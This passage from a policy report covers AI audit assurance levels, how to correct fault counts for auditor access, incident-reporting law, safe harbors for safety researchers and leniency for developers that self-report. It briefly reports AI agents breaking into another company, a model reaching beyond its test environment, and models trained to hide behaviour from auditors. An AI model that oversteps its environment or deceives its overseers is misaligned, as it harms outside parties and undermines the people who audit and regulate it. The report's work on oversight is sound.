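| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
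| AAL-3 | Several years | All models' weights, the training data, internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware, offices at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with current methods. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach probably would not have met even AAL-1, because the researchers had so little time and access.

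Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 makes selective disclosure much easier to detect. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests and can discover that the company published only the flattering results. If two companies both did this, the one that allowed the deeper audit would be caught, so its report needs to say that the other company's audit couldn't have found the same problem.

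Auditors can also go wrong by examining whatever is easiest to inspect. A company may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a much riskier model that only its staff use. An auditor who checks only the chatbot may write an accurate report that gives a misleading impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess whole companies, and to assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason. Buyers in the unravelling argument also assume the worst about silence, but auditors have better grounds for doing so because they know what the company refused to show.

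Companies would worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the company's offices or on monitored laptops, as people do when they examine a company's secrets before a merger. Software that lets the company and the auditor hide their material from each other is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

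Cost is a minor objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. For a start-up that makes an AI legal assistant and earns $2 million a year, even a $300,000 audit would cost 15% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues accept that cheaper audits make sense where mistakes would do less harm.

Their proposal also reduces the penalty for openness by letting companies fix problems before the auditor publishes. The owner of an open system could then get credit for fixing 60 faults instead of blame for having them, provided the report describes them as fixed.

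### Adjusting two audits for access

Readers can tell from an assurance level that they shouldn't compare two fault counts directly, but not how to correct the counts. Suppose an auditor with AAL-2 access lists 45 faults in Company A's model and another with AAL-1 access lists 30 in Company B's, so that B looks better.

One correction is to count only the faults that both auditors could have found. If A's auditor found 15 faults through ordinary queries and the other 30 through logs and documents that B's auditor never saw, the comparison becomes 15 faults for A against 30 for B, and A looks better.

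The auditors could also estimate how many faults they missed. Before the audits, an independent team trains 20 known faults into a test copy of each model without telling the auditors what they are. A's auditor finds 15 of the 20 (75%), and B's finds 5 (25%). Dividing each auditor's original count by that auditor's share gives an estimate of 60 faults for A and 120 for B.

| | Company A | Company B |
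|---|---|---|
| Faults in the audit report | 45 | 30 |
| Faults found through queries that both auditors could make | 15 | 30 |
| Planted faults found | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimated total of real faults | 60 | 120 |

The estimates are rough. With only 20 planted faults, the usual statistical margins run from about 50 to 90 for A's total and from about 60 to 350 for B's. The planted faults might also be easier or harder to find than real ones. In the experiments on hidden behaviour, the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models to conceal that behaviour.

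Company B would have to let someone retrain a copy of its model, which a secretive company might well refuse. The simpler correction doesn't need the company's permission, but it requires auditors to record how they found each fault and to start with the same set of queries.

### When a company has to report an incident

Mandatory reporting could reduce selection bias, because a regulator that hears about every company's failures doesn't have to rely on volunteers. How well it works depends on what companies have to report.

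California's SB 53, the law that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers:

- harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
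- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that California officials decided the Hugging Face breach didn't meet this threshold. A developer whose agents broke into another company in the same way could therefore have kept quiet without violating California's reporting rule.

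Other American laws might not have required a report either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour does not harm customers, investors or private data.

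The federal task force's demand in October was much broader. It called immediate reporting a national security obligation, but its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders later warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force gave itself until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Defence official Emil Michael is building the reporting system, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

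A warning about late reports mostly threatens companies that eventually report. The government usually learns that a notification was late when it arrives, as the Philadelphia police did. A company that never reports has little to fear unless someone else discovers the incident.

Voluntary guidance from three federal agencies sets a much lower threshold than California's law. Hoefer explains that the guidance treats significant actions that an AI agent takes without instructions as an incident if they compromise the operator's controls, even when nobody outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses, events that could easily have become incidents, and advises companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

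GovAI wants the law to cover near misses too, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. One of its less obvious proposals would make silence riskier by making it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a developer is more likely to admit responsibility if the victim can identify it anyway.

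The other is to specify which records developers must keep. If companies have to report only what they know, they could benefit from not looking. A developer that reads only a tenth of its test records, as in the earlier example, could easily miss every break-in and have nothing to report. If it had to keep the other nine-tenths, an investigator could find the break-ins later. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, which the EU's rules don't require. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach.

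A developer that searches thoroughly for near misses might report 500 in a year while a careless one reports five, and a newspaper that obtained both totals could easily rank the careless one as safer. California avoids this by exempting incident reports from public records requests and, starting in 2027, publishing only anonymous summaries. This protects careful developers from unfair headlines but also stops customers from finding out which developers have the most serious incidents.

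AI regulators can borrow from industries that have already made these choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The systems' designers had to decide whether to make reporting compulsory, whether to allow anonymous reports, and whether to send reports to an agency with the power to punish.

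Mandatory reporting would also make it easier to interpret the FTC's behaviour. Mascellino notes that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Meta reported its incident in August, but the FTC sent its first document demands only to OpenAI and Anthropic. This slightly weakens the suspicion that the agency simply pursued any company that disclosed an incident, although Meta's may have been less serious. If every developer had to report, researchers could compare how the FTC treated similar incidents without guessing what other companies had not disclosed.

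### Protecting researchers who test closed systems

Uninvited auditors take a legal risk that depends partly on how open the system is. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which some safety tests require. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can test it without an account that the developer could close, which gives cautious researchers one more reason to choose open models.

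In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to reduce this risk by promising not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and followed the rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. These promises would make closed systems safer to audit without making open ones harder to audit, so they should reduce selection.

The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon might ask the same questions as a person testing whether the model will provide them. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, and making sure victims can still hold someone responsible for harm. For example, a company could require researchers to register before running dangerous tests and to report any working attack privately before publishing it.

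Registration also lets a company turn away critics it dislikes if the company decides who qualifies, so an outside body would be a better judge. There is little evidence so far about how much these protections change what researchers study. A simple test would be to count critical findings about a company before and after it adopted them, and compare the change with that at companies that didn't.

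A safe harbor protects researchers from being sued, but it doesn't give them any more access to the system. In the experiments on hidden behaviour, the most successful tool relied on controls that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A company that wanted its system audited as thoroughly as an open model would have to provide those controls as well as the safe harbor.

### Leniency for developers that report themselves

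GovAI also proposes that governments try out safe harbors for developers that report their own failures early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

How much this would help depends on which costs the protection covers. Suppose a developer discovers that its model broke into another company, and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. If someone does, the developer expects a $1 million fine and $5 million in lawsuits, so staying silent costs it $1.2 million on average. If it reports the break-in and the regulator waives the whole fine, it still faces the $5 million in lawsuits, so staying silent is cheaper.

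Now suppose plaintiffs can't use the report itself as evidence, and this reduces the expected cost of lawsuits to $1 million. Reporting becomes slightly cheaper than silence, but only if the regulator also waives the fine. If the developer still had to pay it, reporting would cost $2 million. The developer needs both protections here, so a regulator that offers only to waive fines may receive fewer reports than it expects.

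The strongest argument against leniency is that it could let a company escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it. Under a compromise in American transport law, plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can still sue and prove their case in other ways. An AI company's victims could likewise keep their right to compensation and to the underlying logs, and lose only the right to use the company's own report as evidence. Similarly, under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies avoided punishment but still owed the money they had saved by breaking the rules.

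Aviation also shows how to limit leniency to honest mistakes. American pilots who report a safety problem to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can avoid a penalty for breaking a flight rule, but not if they broke it deliberately, committed a crime or had an accident. Pilots have more reason than AI companies to trust such an offer, because NASA doesn't enforce flight rules and removes their names from the reports. An AI company would be harder to disguise, because only a few developers train the most advanced models and a detailed account of an incident could easily reveal which one was responsible.

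*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes another approach, a voluntary scheme in which developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. If a developer still had $6 million on deposit and a 20% chance of being caught hiding an incident, silence would cost it another $1.2 million on average. The incentive would weaken as the scheme repaid the money, and with $1 million left, the expected loss would be $200,000. A new deposit each year would solve that problem, but a developer that never joined would have no deposit to lose.
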